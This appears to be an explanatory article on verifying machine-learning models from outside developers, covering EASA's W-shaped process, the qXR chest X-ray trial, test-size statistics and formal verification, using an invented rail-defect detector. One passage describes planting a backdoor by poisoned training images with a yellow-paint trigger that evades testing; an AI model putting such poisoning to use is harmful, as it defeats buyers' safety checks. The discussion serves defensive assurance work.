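# Design verification of machine-learning models and the authentication of outside developers

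## What is design verification, and what changes when someone else builds the model?

Design verification means showing, with evidence, that a design meets its stated requirements. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from example data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, so its design includes the data and the training procedure as well as the resulting program. Many organisations commission, buy, download or rent their models from an outside developer, meaning any party beyond the buyer's control that trains, adapts or hosts a model. The buyer still has to decide whether to rely on the model, but may see only part of its design.

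Verification differs from validation, which means showing that the finished product serves its intended use. A product can meet every stated requirement and still fail its users, because the requirements can be wrong. "Validation" also has other meanings. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a draft aviation standard, ED-324, in which validation means checking that the requirements are correct, complete and suitable. EUROCAE, the European body drafting the standard jointly with the American body SAE, aims to publish it on 31 December 2026. Data scientists also use the term "validation data set" for data that they use to tune a model during training. Validation in the first sense, showing that the product does its job in use, matters most to a buyer.

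### A model that passed one check and failed the other

qXR, a model from the Indian company Qure.ai, marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. It holds a European CE certificate as a medical device. Earlier accuracy tests had shown high sensitivity (it flags most real abnormalities) and high specificity (it leaves most clear images alone), according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, an interview study that ran alongside a large trial of the model. On that evidence qXR had passed verification.

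The trial, LungIMPACT, tested whether the model would help patients get a lung cancer diagnosis sooner. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 X-rays from five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, the model flagged suspicious X-rays for immediate reporting. Radiologists could see the model's markings on all days, with or without this prioritisation. With prioritisation, the median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.84), and the median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups.

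Woznitza and colleagues think the hospitals lacked the capacity to turn a quicker report into a quicker scan, which would mean the model sped up a step that was not holding patients back. An earlier study by members of the same team supports this explanation. In that study, radiographers read the X-ray at once and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

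Verification did find some errors. Expert reviewers examined the X-rays on which the model and the radiology report disagreed. The model had marked an opacity in 354 of the 387 cancers in that group, but the reviewers judged 107 of those marks to be mistaken. Still, a somewhat more accurate model would probably have met the same bottleneck. The trial also tested only the prioritisation, so it doesn't show whether having the model at all is beneficial.

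### An invented example: the track-defect detector

Suppose a railway operator wants to find damaged track from images that cameras on its trains collect. It commissions a track-defect detector from an outside developer. The operator, the developer and every number in the example are invented. The main requirement is that the detector may miss at most 1 in 1,000 listed defects within its operating domain, which can be written as a conditional probability:

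P(no alarm | a listed defect is in view, and conditions are within the operating domain) ≤ 0.001

Both conditions narrow the promise. "Listed" damage is damage that appears in the operator's catalogue, such as cracked rails and missing bolts. Other kinds do not count. The operating domain is the set of stated conditions under which the model should work, such as daylight, dry or wet track, and trains below a certain speed. If the domain excludes snow, the detector can miss every crack under snow and still comply.

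The requirement also puts no limit on false alarms. A detector that raised an alarm at every sleeper would never miss a defect, so it would pass verification. But it would be useless, because the operator's inspectors would still have to walk the whole line. A sensible operator would add a limit if someone thought of it.

### What belongs to the design

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has drawn up a detailed inventory of what a developer of learned systems should specify and record. It appears in EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which came out in 2024. Applied to the detector, the main parts are these:

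- The requirements, including the operating domain and the limit on missed defects.
- The data: the track images, their labels, where they came from, and how the developer split them between training and testing.
- The architecture, meaning the arrangement of mathematical operations through which an image passes.
- The training procedure, which covers the learning algorithm, the measure of error it tries to reduce, the settings, the starting values, and the hardware and software that ran it.
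- The weights, the numbers set by training that determine what the model computes.
- The inference model, which is the converted version that runs in the product.

A model is a function f(x; w) that takes an input x, here an image, and computes an output using the weights w. Training produces the weights as w = Train(D, A, h, s), where D is the data, A the architecture, h the settings and s the random starting point. Changing any of these four produces different weights and usually somewhat different behaviour.

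Training determines what a model does, whereas compiling, which turns source code into a file a computer can run, is supposed to preserve what the programmer wrote. Aviation Today (2021) quoted this point from a report by EASA and Daedalean, a company developing machine-learning avionics: unlike compilation, "the whole training process influences the output". A developer who swaps one batch of track images for another has therefore changed the design, even if the code is the same.

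The inference model needs its own place on the list because it can differ from the trained model. Developers train on powerful machines and then convert the trained model to run on a smaller computer, often by rounding the weights to fewer digits. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this conversion can introduce subtle discrepancies. Even these matter under the operator's limit, which allows the detector to miss only ten of 10,000 listed defects. If rounding changes five borderline cases from "defect" to "sound", it uses up half the allowance.

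### Why nobody can trace a requirement to a weight

In ordinary safety-critical software, a reviewer can find the code that implements a given requirement. If the requirement is to raise an alarm when the gap between two rails exceeds 20 millimetres, some line of code compares the measured gap with 20. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to record these links in both directions. Developers trace from requirements to code to find requirements that nobody implemented, and from code back to requirements to find code that nobody asked for. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) describes the aim as being able to justify each line of embedded code as the implementation of some requirement.

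The detector's code repeatedly multiplies and adds numbers, and no line of it is specific to cracks. With different weights, much the same code could sort photographs of birds. What the model has learned about cracks is spread across a very large number of weights, many of which also affect how it treats bolts and shadows. No requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.0137 rather than 0.0142.

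The usual check for unrequested code fails for the same reason. Testers of ordinary software measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run, and closely examine the rest. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites a finding that one randomly picked input achieved 100% coverage of a network's code. Every image runs through all of the arithmetic, so testers learn almost nothing from full coverage.

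*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues instead that neural networks break the standard's assumption that the same input always gives the same output. This seems wrong for a model like the detector, which is a fixed calculation once training ends and the weights stay fixed. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs of such systems as "neither random nor unpredictable". The operator can repeat a test and expect the same answer, but cannot read the weights to learn why the model gave that answer or what it would do with an untested image.

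Dmitriev and colleagues offer a way to meet the standard for aircraft software of low criticality. They treat the trained network itself as the detailed requirements from which programmers write the code. At Level D, the second lowest of the standard's five levels, developers don't have to trace requirements that detailed, so the method complies with the standard without supplying the missing links. For anything more critical, the evidence can't come from the weights and has to come mostly from controls on data and training and from tests of the result.

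### Four ways to get a model from someone else

A buyer with black-box access to a model can only send inputs and read the outputs, while a buyer with white-box access can also read the weights. Neither kind of access includes the data or the training procedure, so a buyer can have all of a model's weights and still know nothing about where it came from.

A buyer has the most influence when it commissions the training, because it writes the requirements and negotiates the contract. The railway operator could ask for the images, labels, training code and logs. The developer may refuse some of this, perhaps because the images belong to other customers. Even under a generous contract, the operator sees only what the developer hands over, which may not cover everything the developer did.

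The developer of purchased or downloaded weights trained them before the buyer was involved, and to its own requirements. Under EASA's guidance, a company that builds such a model into an aircraft system prepares only a test data set and relies on the supplier's documentation for much of the evidence about training. If that evidence falls short, the company must itself meet the objectives that the documentation was meant to cover, which is hard for a training run it did not observe. The guidance also calls for switching off functions the buyer does not need. Hiding an unwanted output category is fairly easy, but the traceability problem makes it difficult to know what else the weights can do.

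An adapted base model is one that somebody has already trained for another task and that a developer retrains on a smaller set of new examples. The developer often leaves the early layers, which detect edges and colours, unchanged. The buyer may know everything about the adaptation and very little about the base. The other arrangements can also involve a base model without the buyer knowing. For example, the railway's developer might start from a downloaded one and never mention it, unless the contract requires it to.

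The last arrangement is the hosted service, where the model stays on the provider's computers. The LungIMPACT hospitals used qXR this way, sending pseudonymised X-rays to the cloud and getting marked images back. The provider can replace a hosted model between queries. Woznitza and colleagues report that the software stayed unchanged throughout the trial, but an ordinary customer would need a contract term requiring this and a way to detect a breach.

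The table sets out what the buyer can usually see. A contract can improve any row.

| Arrangement | Data and training procedure | Weights | Version that runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned training | Whatever the contract obliges the developer to show | Usually, on delivery | Yes, if the buyer runs it |
| Purchased or downloaded weights | The supplier's documentation | Yes, unless they come inside a compiled library | Yes; the buyer often does the conversion |
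| Adapted base model | Often good for the adaptation, documentation at best for the base | Usually | Yes, if the buyer runs it |
| Hosted service | The provider's documentation | No | Only its answers |

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose the finished detector arrives as a file with a certificate attached. The operator should check whether the certificate shows who made the model, that it was made as agreed, or that it meets the requirements, rather than treat it as a general sign of trustworthiness.

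Authentication means confirming who made a model and that the copy received is the one they released. It relies on two standard tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. A digital signature is a code that the developer computes, normally from the hash, with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. A valid signature on the detector shows that the holder of the developer's key signed exactly this file, but it doesn't show that the model is good.

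Whether the developer kept to the agreement depends on how it built the model. The contract might require it to train on the operator's own images, follow a particular training procedure and avoid any base model of unknown origin. A developer could ignore all these terms and still deliver a detector that misses very few defects, or follow every term and deliver a poor one, for example because the operator's images included hardly any cracked rails in the rain.

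That leaves the requirements, which verification proper deals with. Regulators disagree about how far evidence of a sound process can replace evidence about the product. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration is uneasy about ED-324 because the draft emphasises development processes over evaluation of the deployed model. The agency wants specific evidence about the system that will fly, such as its expected error and how much its output shifts when the input changes slightly. The concern seems fair, especially for a buyer, who usually has less access to the process than to the product. But product tests also have a gap, which a dishonest developer can exploit.

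A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only on inputs chosen by whoever planted it. Suppose someone at the developer adds training images of cracked rails with a dab of yellow paint beside the crack, and labels them "sound". The detector learns to ignore any crack next to yellow paint. The operator's test images contain no such paint, so the measured miss rate stays below 1 in 1,000, and the signature on the file is genuine. An accurate record of the training data would show the doctored images, but that record is the part of the design the operator is least likely to see.

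## How is a model design checked against its requirements?

The track-defect detector with the yellow-paint backdoor would have passed a check based on tests alone. A check therefore also needs evidence about how the developer built the model, and EASA has set out what that evidence should look like in what it calls the W-shaped process. Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side through tests of larger and larger assemblies. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W.

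The scheme is guidance rather than law. At each step, the developer checks something against a criterion and files a record. A buyer who was not present for the training has little besides these records to judge the model by.

| Step | What the developer checks | Against what | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements allocated to the model | Whether the requirements and operating domain are correct and complete | The needs of the larger system, with review by subject experts | Agreed requirements, including any that arise later |
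| Data requirements | Whether the demands on the data suit the intended use | The operating domain | Required accuracy, origin, labelling and independence |
| Data preparation | The collected, labelled and cleaned data | The data requirements | A trail from each data set back to its sources |
| Training | Errors on the validation data | Performance targets set before training | Training curves and validation results |
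| Verification of the training process | Whether training still gives similar results when the data or starting point changes | Limits on variation set before training | An analysis of stability and reproducibility |
| Verification of the trained model | Errors on the test data, and behaviour under noise and in bad conditions | The model requirements | Test results and a final description of the model |
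| Conversion | Every change to the model after training | Permitted differences in output | A list of changes, tools and assumptions |
| Verification of the inference model | Errors on the same test data | The trained model's results | Test results, with an explanation of any difference |
| Integration | The model on its final hardware, then with real sensors | The requirements for the whole component | Test results, and an analysis of whether the tests cover every requirement |

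Finally, the developer reviews the verification itself, a step that EASA calls "verification of verification". This includes confirming that the test procedures were correct and that the test data covered the whole operating domain.

### Writing a requirement that somebody can test

The railway's requirement allows at most 1 miss in 1,000 listed defects within the operating domain, but a developer could interpret "miss", "listed", "in view" and "operating domain" in ways that let almost any detector pass.

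*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, published in 2021 by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, describes a method for this stage. Engineers first state what the whole system must do to be safe, then restate it as requirements on the model alone. These include performance requirements (how often or how exactly the model must be right) and robustness requirements (which changes in the input it must cope with). In one example, a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing must not hit anyone. The model only receives images, so its requirements have to be about finding people in them.

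A requirement on the model can then become a test or a formal property. A test runs the model on held-back examples and counts the errors. A formal property is a mathematical statement about every input of some kind. "Finds 999 cracks in 1,000" has to be a test, because nobody has a mathematical definition of all pictures of cracks. "Brightening this image by up to 10% never removes the alarm" can be a formal property, although EASA notes that formal methods so far appear limited to such local statements.

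The railway operator can start by defining a miss. Suppose each defect appears in three consecutive images as the train passes. One alarm is enough, so a miss should mean that none of the three images raises one. If errors in the three images were independent, the model could miss 10% of defects in single images and still comply, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. But the three images share the same light, dirt and camera. If grease disguises 1 crack in 500 so well that the model misses it every time, the miss rate for cracks is at least 0.002. So the operator should set the limit per defect and per pass, and should not accept a figure the developer got by multiplying single-image results.

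The operator defines "in view" without reference to the model. A defect is in view if at least 80% of it lies inside the image and no solid object covers it. Grease is not a solid object, so the developer cannot argue that it put a crack out of view. The alarm must also point to within one metre of the defect, because an inspector who walks to that spot will see it.

Next, the listed defects need sizes. "Cracked rail" becomes "a crack at least 1 mm wide and 20 mm long". If the model can only recognise a crack at least two pixels wide, each pixel must cover no more than 0.5 mm of rail. A train at 30 metres per second travels 0.5 mm in 1/60,000 of a second, so a longer exposure would smear the crack by more than a pixel. The requirement on the model therefore limits the cameras' resolution and exposure time. EASA calls requirements that emerge in this way "derived", and wants developers to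 pass them to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

If a single limit on the miss rate covered the whole catalogue, a detector could pass while missing a rare defect too often. Suppose cracked rails make up 1% of listed defects. A detector that misses one cracked rail in ten and nothing else has an overall miss rate of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and passes. The operator should therefore apply the limit to each kind of defect separately, even though this makes testing much more expensive, because cracked rails are hard to obtain.

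EASA distinguishes the system's operating domain from the conditions in which the model has to work. The model's domain can be narrower, and it can include image properties such as contrast or blur from a vibrating camera. The railway's trains run in snow, but its detector only has to work in daylight, on dry or wet track, at up to 30 metres per second. Snow therefore has to be detected so that inspectors can be sent out on foot. EASA's minimum requirements include monitoring the domain and detecting inputs from outside it, which are easy to overlook when thinking only about accuracy.

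### From the operating domain to the data

Hawkins and colleagues ask whether data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the railway, most photographs that inspectors took by hand from beside the track would not be relevant, since the detector will be used on views looking down from a moving train.

Completeness is harder to check. EASA suggests dividing the operating domain into cells and counting the examples in each. With four bands of daylight, dry or wet track, three speed bands, and wooden or concrete sleepers, the railway has 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 cells. With five kinds of defect, it needs examples of 240 combinations. If a combination has no examples, such as missing bolts on wet track with wooden sleepers at dusk, the developer knows what to collect next. EASA's final check is less demanding and covers performance across all pairs of domain parameters. That would reveal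 a weakness on wet track at dusk, but it could miss one that appears only when the sleepers are also wooden.

Label accuracy matters more than usual when the permitted error is so small. Suppose the test set contains 10,000 images labelled "defect", and 0.5% of those labels are wrong because the track was sound. A perfect detector would report no defect in these 50 images and so appear to miss 50 defects, five times the ten that the limit allows. It is worse if the labellers overlook the faintest cracks, because the detector can then miss all of them without the test recording a miss. The operator would need inspectors on the track, not just people looking at the same images, to establish what was there.

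A balanced test set has enough examples of the rare kinds of defect. The developer can include many images of cracked rails without distorting the miss rate, as long as they calculate a separate rate for each kind of defect. But they have to measure the false-alarm rate on long runs of ordinary track, because a collection in which half the images show damage can't be used to estimate false alarms per kilometre.

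EASA also asks that the test data share no data point with the training or validation data, at least for safety-related uses. Read literally, this is too weak for the railway. Photographs of the same crack taken on Monday and Tuesday are different data points, but a model that has memorised the first will probably recognise the second. The operator should instead divide the data by stretch of line, so that no crack in the test data also appears in the training or validation data.

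The model requirements that come out of all this might read as follows:

- For each kind of defect in the catalogue, at most 1 in 1,000 goes without an alarm within one metre, counted per train pass and within the operating domain.
- The detector raises at most one false alarm per 10 km of track.
- Changing the brightness of an image by up to 10% removes no more than 1 alarm in 10,000.
- The detector processes 60 images per second. (Each image covers 1.5 metres of track, and three images of every spot at 30 metres per second means a new image every half metre.)
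- The converted model disagrees with the trained one on at most 1 test defect in 10,000.

### Checking the training and the trained model

During training, the developer tries different settings, compares the results on the validation data, and repeats until the model performs well enough. EASA wants the validation results and the training curves, which show how the error fell during training. It also wants evidence that the result was not due to chance. If the developer retrains the detector from a different random start, or with a few images replaced, the new detector should perform about as well. A developer who ran twenty trainings and delivered the only good model would have trouble showing this. The evidence is also useful to the buyer, because an unstable training procedure may produce a worse model at the next update.

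One of EASA's objectives asks for more than current theory can deliver. The developer should state a generalisation bound, which is a guaranteed limit on the gap between the error in training and the error in use. A classical bound has the form

gap < √[(d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training examples, d measures how complex the family of models is, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose d is one million, which is modest for a network that processes images. To bring the gap below 0.001, the railway would need about 17 trillion images. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data, and accepts bounds from testing instead, which require a large test set. How large is a statistical question in its own right.

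The developer then runs the trained model on the test data. EASA wants the developer to count errors and also run two kinds of stress test. Stability tests apply the small disturbances that the model will meet in service, such as sensor noise. Robustness tests use adverse conditions such as fog, inputs from outside the operating domain, and "adversarial" cases designed to make the model fail. Only the adversarial cases might catch a planted backdoor, and only if the tester happens to include its trigger, such as yellow paint.

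### Conversion and integration

Conversion usually removes the parts of the model needed only for training, and it may also round the weights. EASA lets the developer make these changes at a late stage only if the model's behaviour stays within tolerances set in advance. For a change that does affect behaviour, the developer must return to the training stage and repeat its tests. For the railway, rounding is harmless if the model stays within the tolerance of 1 defect in 10,000.

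The developer repeats the performance, stability and robustness tests on the inference model, and must also consider differences between the training computers and the final hardware, such as their mathematical libraries. EASA does not require this comparison if the developer verifies all of the model's properties on the final hardware. Verifying them there looks like the better choice for a buyer, who can then ignore the training computers. Integration tests come last, on the final hardware and then with the actual sensors. A detector that passed every test on stored images could still fail with the actual sensors because the camera on the train compresses its pictures.

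### How medical regulators put it

In medical device rules, design inputs are the requirements for a device, and design outputs are the results of the design work. For a learned system, the outputs include the trained model and its specifications. Verification confirms that the outputs meet the inputs.

The US Food and Drug Administration applied these ideas to learned systems in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. The agency asks manufacturers to explain where their data came from, how they established the correct answers, and how they kept test data out of development. It also asks for results by patient subgroup, for much the same reason that the railway needs a separate limit for cracked rails. A 2026 draft on the device life cycle from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, likewise includes checking outputs against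 inputs.

The aviation scheme divides the work into smaller steps and leaves records of the intermediate ones, such as the comparison of the trained model with the converted one. The medical comparison gives the manufacturer more freedom over how to get from input to output. Which is better for a buyer depends on whether the buyer can see the records. If the developer keeps them private, the buyer has little more than the developer's assurance that it followed a detailed process.

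### Where the aviation rules stand

No part of EASA's scheme is binding yet. EASA published its first proposal for rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation. The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to EASA's statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect these specifications to the existing rules for particular parts of aviation.

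That second proposal was still missing from the list of recent work that EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September. The same month, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as "moving toward" domain-specific requirements. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the guidance behind the W-shaped process. It adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI, and systems that operate with no person present. Comments closed on 12 August.

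The industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also late. In mid-2025 EUROCAE listed the target date as the end of that year. By August the target was June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft. The first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. The target is now 31 December 2026, and EUROCAE doesn't expect the supporting information and worked use cases until June 2027, so anyone who has to apply the standard in its first six months will have no official examples.

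The standard's first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It will go no higher than level C, the middle of aviation's five assurance levels. The draft that SAE International and EUROCAE presented also leaves out information security, so an outside developer could follow the standard's process and still have someone on staff who doctors the images. EASA covers deliberate data poisoning under its security objectives rather than under learning assurance, and EUROCAE is drafting a separate report on security.

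### Do the phases fit the way people train models?

Critics often complain that schemes like this assume an orderly sequence. Developers of learned systems often find out what data they need by training a model and watching it fail. They then collect more data, change the settings and try again. The requirements, data and model all change together, so a record that shows them in a neat order may have been written afterwards.

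EASA describes the process as highly iterative, and warns that going back to fix a weakness may invalidate the test data and force the developer to create a new independent set. This is because each retest on the same data gives an inadequate model another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a version of the detector truly misses 15 defects in 10,000, when the limit is ten. It has about a 12% chance of passing on a test set with 10,000 defects. If the developer tries ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 72%. Versions of the same model tend to fail on the same images, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 12%.

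The scheme allows for iteration, but each fresh test set requires another 10,000 defects, which the railway may not have for rare kinds. This gives the developer a strong reason to reuse the old set without saying so, and the final test report would look the same either way. EASA's requirement for version control of the data sets helps only if somebody also logs every test run. An operator could avoid much of the problem by keeping the test images itself, running the tests, and telling the developer only whether the model passed. Even then, it should limit the number of attempts.

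### Can anyone write down what a crack looks like?

The other, more fundamental complaint is that the requirements are incomplete, so checking a design against them proves less than it seems to. The railway wants a learned model because nobody can write rules that pick out cracks in images, and without such rules nobody can fully specify the task. EASA partly agrees, saying that the behaviour of learned systems "may be difficult to describe fully" by breaking requirements down in the usual way. It also said in earlier guidance that nobody can codify every possible background in an image.

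In practice, the labelled examples serve as the missing requirement, so a crack is whatever the labellers marked as a crack. This is why so many of the objectives concern data, and the question becomes whether the examples cover everything that matters.

One reply is to describe the operating domain in more detail. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) offers a method for this and applies it to PYCASX, an airborne collision avoidance system. The resulting domain description was more detailed than others for the same task. But collision avoidance is an easier case than interpreting photographs of rails, because its inputs are a few quantities such as distance and speed, and because the network compresses an existing system that engineers can check every answer against.

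Another reply is to measure whether the data are complete. EASA commissioned a two-year project to find ways of doing so. Its *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) drew on more than 80 references and tested a selection of methods on data from aviation tasks. Most of the methods were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness directly, all of them gave "fuzzy" information, and experts still had to interpret the results. The report considered the results encouraging overall and dismissed few of the methods. Still, the railway could use a cell count or a similarity score only to find some of the gaps in its data, not to show that the data are complete.

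One of the project's tasks, finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, closely resembles the railway's. Galibert and colleagues give its target as 95% accuracy, with the aim of detecting all or most of the damage. If that means finding 95% of the damage, the target allows 50 times as many misses as the railway's limit. The railway's limit is invented, but people write down numbers like it when they think about safety before they think about how to test it.

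The most convincing reply accepts that requirements may have unnoticed gaps and limits the harm those gaps can do. The aviation standard caps the assurance level at C so that such a gap cannot by itself cause the worst accidents. EASA gave Halldale a similar reason for restricting how critical the first AI systems may be, and it wants operators to monitor them in service. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants to go further. It told Halldale that systems whose processing nobody can understand are unsuitable for safety-critical use, which would probably exclude the detector.

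A missed crack can derail a train. Under the reasoning used in aviation, the railway should not rely only on the detector to protect against cracked rails, even if the detector passes every test above. The railway would keep its ultrasonic inspections and use the detector to find damage between inspections.

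## How much can tests and formal proofs establish about a finished model?

A buyer who has the finished detector can test it without the developer's records. Testing uses only the model's outputs, so black-box access is enough. For a few requirements, the buyer can also try to prove that the model meets them on every input of a given kind, but this takes the model's weights and a mathematical statement of the requirement.

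### How many defects does a test need?

Suppose the detector's true miss rate is p. It catches one randomly chosen defect with probability 1 − p, and n independent defects in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If that probability is at most δ, a detector that misses a share p or more would rarely get through all n. A test without a single miss therefore excludes a miss rate of p or more at confidence 1 − δ when

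(1 − p)^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

For the railway's limit of p = 0.001 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), n is 2,995. For p = 0.0001, it is 29,956. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, n is approximately 3/p. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses this approximation to calculate that showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure.

The railway's limit applies to each kind of defect separately, so five kinds need 2,995 defects each, or 14,975 in total. If cracked rails make up 1% of listed defects, the operator would come across almost 300,000 defects before it had 2,995 cracked rails.

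A detector that passes a test at 95% confidence can have much less than a 95% chance of being good. Suppose that of every 100 detectors on the market, 90 have a miss rate just over the limit and ten never miss. All ten perfect detectors pass, and so do four or five of the others, so about three in ten of the detectors that pass are bad. What the buyer already knows about the developer therefore affects how much confidence a pass justifies. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use a method that takes such prior knowledge into account. The assessor states only what earlier evidence supports, and the method calculates the lowest confidence that any belief consistent with that evidence would justify.

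A test that allows no misses is also hard on good detectors. A detector that misses 1 defect in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 defects. Its chance of passing for all five kinds is about 1 in 1,800. The operator can allow some misses, but then it needs a larger test to keep the same confidence:

| Misses allowed | Defects needed for 95% confidence | Chance that a detector with half the permitted miss rate passes |
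|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% |
| 4 | about 9,150 | 52% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 77% |

The earlier test, with 10,000 defects and ten misses allowed, falls well short of 95% confidence, because a detector with a true miss rate of 11 in 10,000 would pass it 46% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) sets the size of a test by limiting in advance both the risk of accepting a bad model and the risk of rejecting a good one. A developer who expects to deliver a good detector also has good reason to ask for a test sized this way.

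### When the numbers mislead

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the same conditions as real use, and that the developer has not trained or tuned the model on them. All three assumptions are easy to break by accident.

Suppose the operator records 2,995 passes over only 100 cracks, about 30 passes for each. If the detector always gives the same answer for the same crack, the test contains only 100 independent trials. A result with no misses then excludes only miss rates above about 3%, 30 times the limit. Milder dependence is hard to avoid, because cracks on one line often share the same steel, traffic and weather. Salako and Muhammad discuss a classifier in a self-driving car that makes successive decisions on the same journey, and call independence "only approximate, at best".

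A mismatch between the test set and real use can be just as serious. Suppose 20% of the defects in service occur on wet track at dusk, where the detector misses 1 in 100, and it misses none elsewhere. Its overall miss rate is 0.002, twice the limit. If the test set has the same mix as real use, the detector has about a 0.2% chance of passing. If only 2% of the test defects come from wet track at dusk, perhaps because fewer photographs are taken in the rain, it has about a 55% chance. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* points out that existing test cases often don't follow the distribution of real use, and that collecting enough labelled ones usually takes a long time.

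Like EASA's guidance, *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, a guide from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, requires test data that is separate from the training data. A buyer of downloaded weights can't check whether a test photograph was used in training, and any photograph that was ever public may have been. The simplest remedy is to take new photographs after the model arrives. These can't have been in the training data, although the developer may have photographed the same cracks earlier.

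The records also need to show what kind of error the model made. Salako and Muhammad studied logs that show when a classifier failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that even cautious use of such logs can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions. For the railway, "four errors in 50,000 images" could mean four needless walks along the track or four missed cracks, so the operator should refuse test results that give only an overall accuracy.

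Even a test that meets every assumption can miss a backdoor like the yellow paint.

### Proving a property for every input in a region

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof instead of a sample of test inputs. The claim to be proved has the form "for every input x in region R, the output f(x) meets condition C". With images, R is usually a box around one picture, containing every version in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount ε. C might be that the model's answer stays the same. If the proof succeeds, the model gives the same answer for every picture in the box, including ones no tester would have thought to try, but the proof doesn't cover pictures outside the box.

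Urban (2024), in *Formal Verification of Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, works through a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and computes:

- u = a + b + 4 and v = 0.5a + 0.5b + 3
- r = 2u + 3v and s = u − v
- A = r − s − 14 and B = 0.5r − 1.5s − 8

The network's answer is whichever of A and B is larger. The task is to prove that it always answers A.

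The simplest method carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step. Since u lies between 4 and 6 and v between 3 and 4, s must lie between 4 − 4 = 0 and 6 − 3 = 3. Continuing in this way puts A between 0 and 10 and B between −4 and 4. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails.

But the network works correctly. The method allowed u to be at its highest while v was at its lowest, which can't happen because both rise with a + b. A better method keeps the formulas in terms of a and b. This gives s = 0.5a + 0.5b + 1, which lies between 1 and 2. Then A = 3a + 3b + 2, which lies between 2 and 8, and B = a + b − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. A is therefore always larger than B, which completes the proof.

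Most networks also contain many units called ReLUs, which replace a negative number with zero and leave a positive one alone. (The example's intermediate values are never negative, so ReLUs would not change them.) When a unit's input could have either sign, a single straight-line formula can't describe its output, so an exact solver considers both cases. With 300 such units there are up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Solvers can rule out most of them early, but in the worst case the solving time still grows exponentially with the number of units.

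Faster methods put straight lines above and below the bend. For a unit whose input z lies between −1 and 1, DeepPoly, one of the methods in Urban's slides, bounds the output between 0 and 0.5z + 0.5. These bounds include some outputs that the network can't produce, so the method may fail to prove something true, but if the software has no bugs, it never proves something false. When the bounds are too loose, a tool can split the region in half, or treat the positive and negative cases of one unit separately, and try again on each part. Given enough time, repeated splitting can settle the question exactly.

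The railway could use such a tool for its requirement that a brightness change of up to 10% removes no more than 1 alarm in 10,000. The tool would check each image at every brightness in the range. To extend the claim to images in general, the operator would still need a sample of 29,956 images, by the formula above, with no failed proofs. At 100 seconds per image, one machine would need about 35 days.

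### The collision-avoidance networks

The ACAS Xu system tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for millions of situations and stored the results in a table. Even after they thinned it by a factor of about 180, the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for current aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to approximate it, each with 300 ReLU units and five inputs such as distance and speed.

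The ACAS Xu networks became the standard test case for formal verification. In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an exact solver for deep networks, and used it to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. One property is that a network must not answer "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished.

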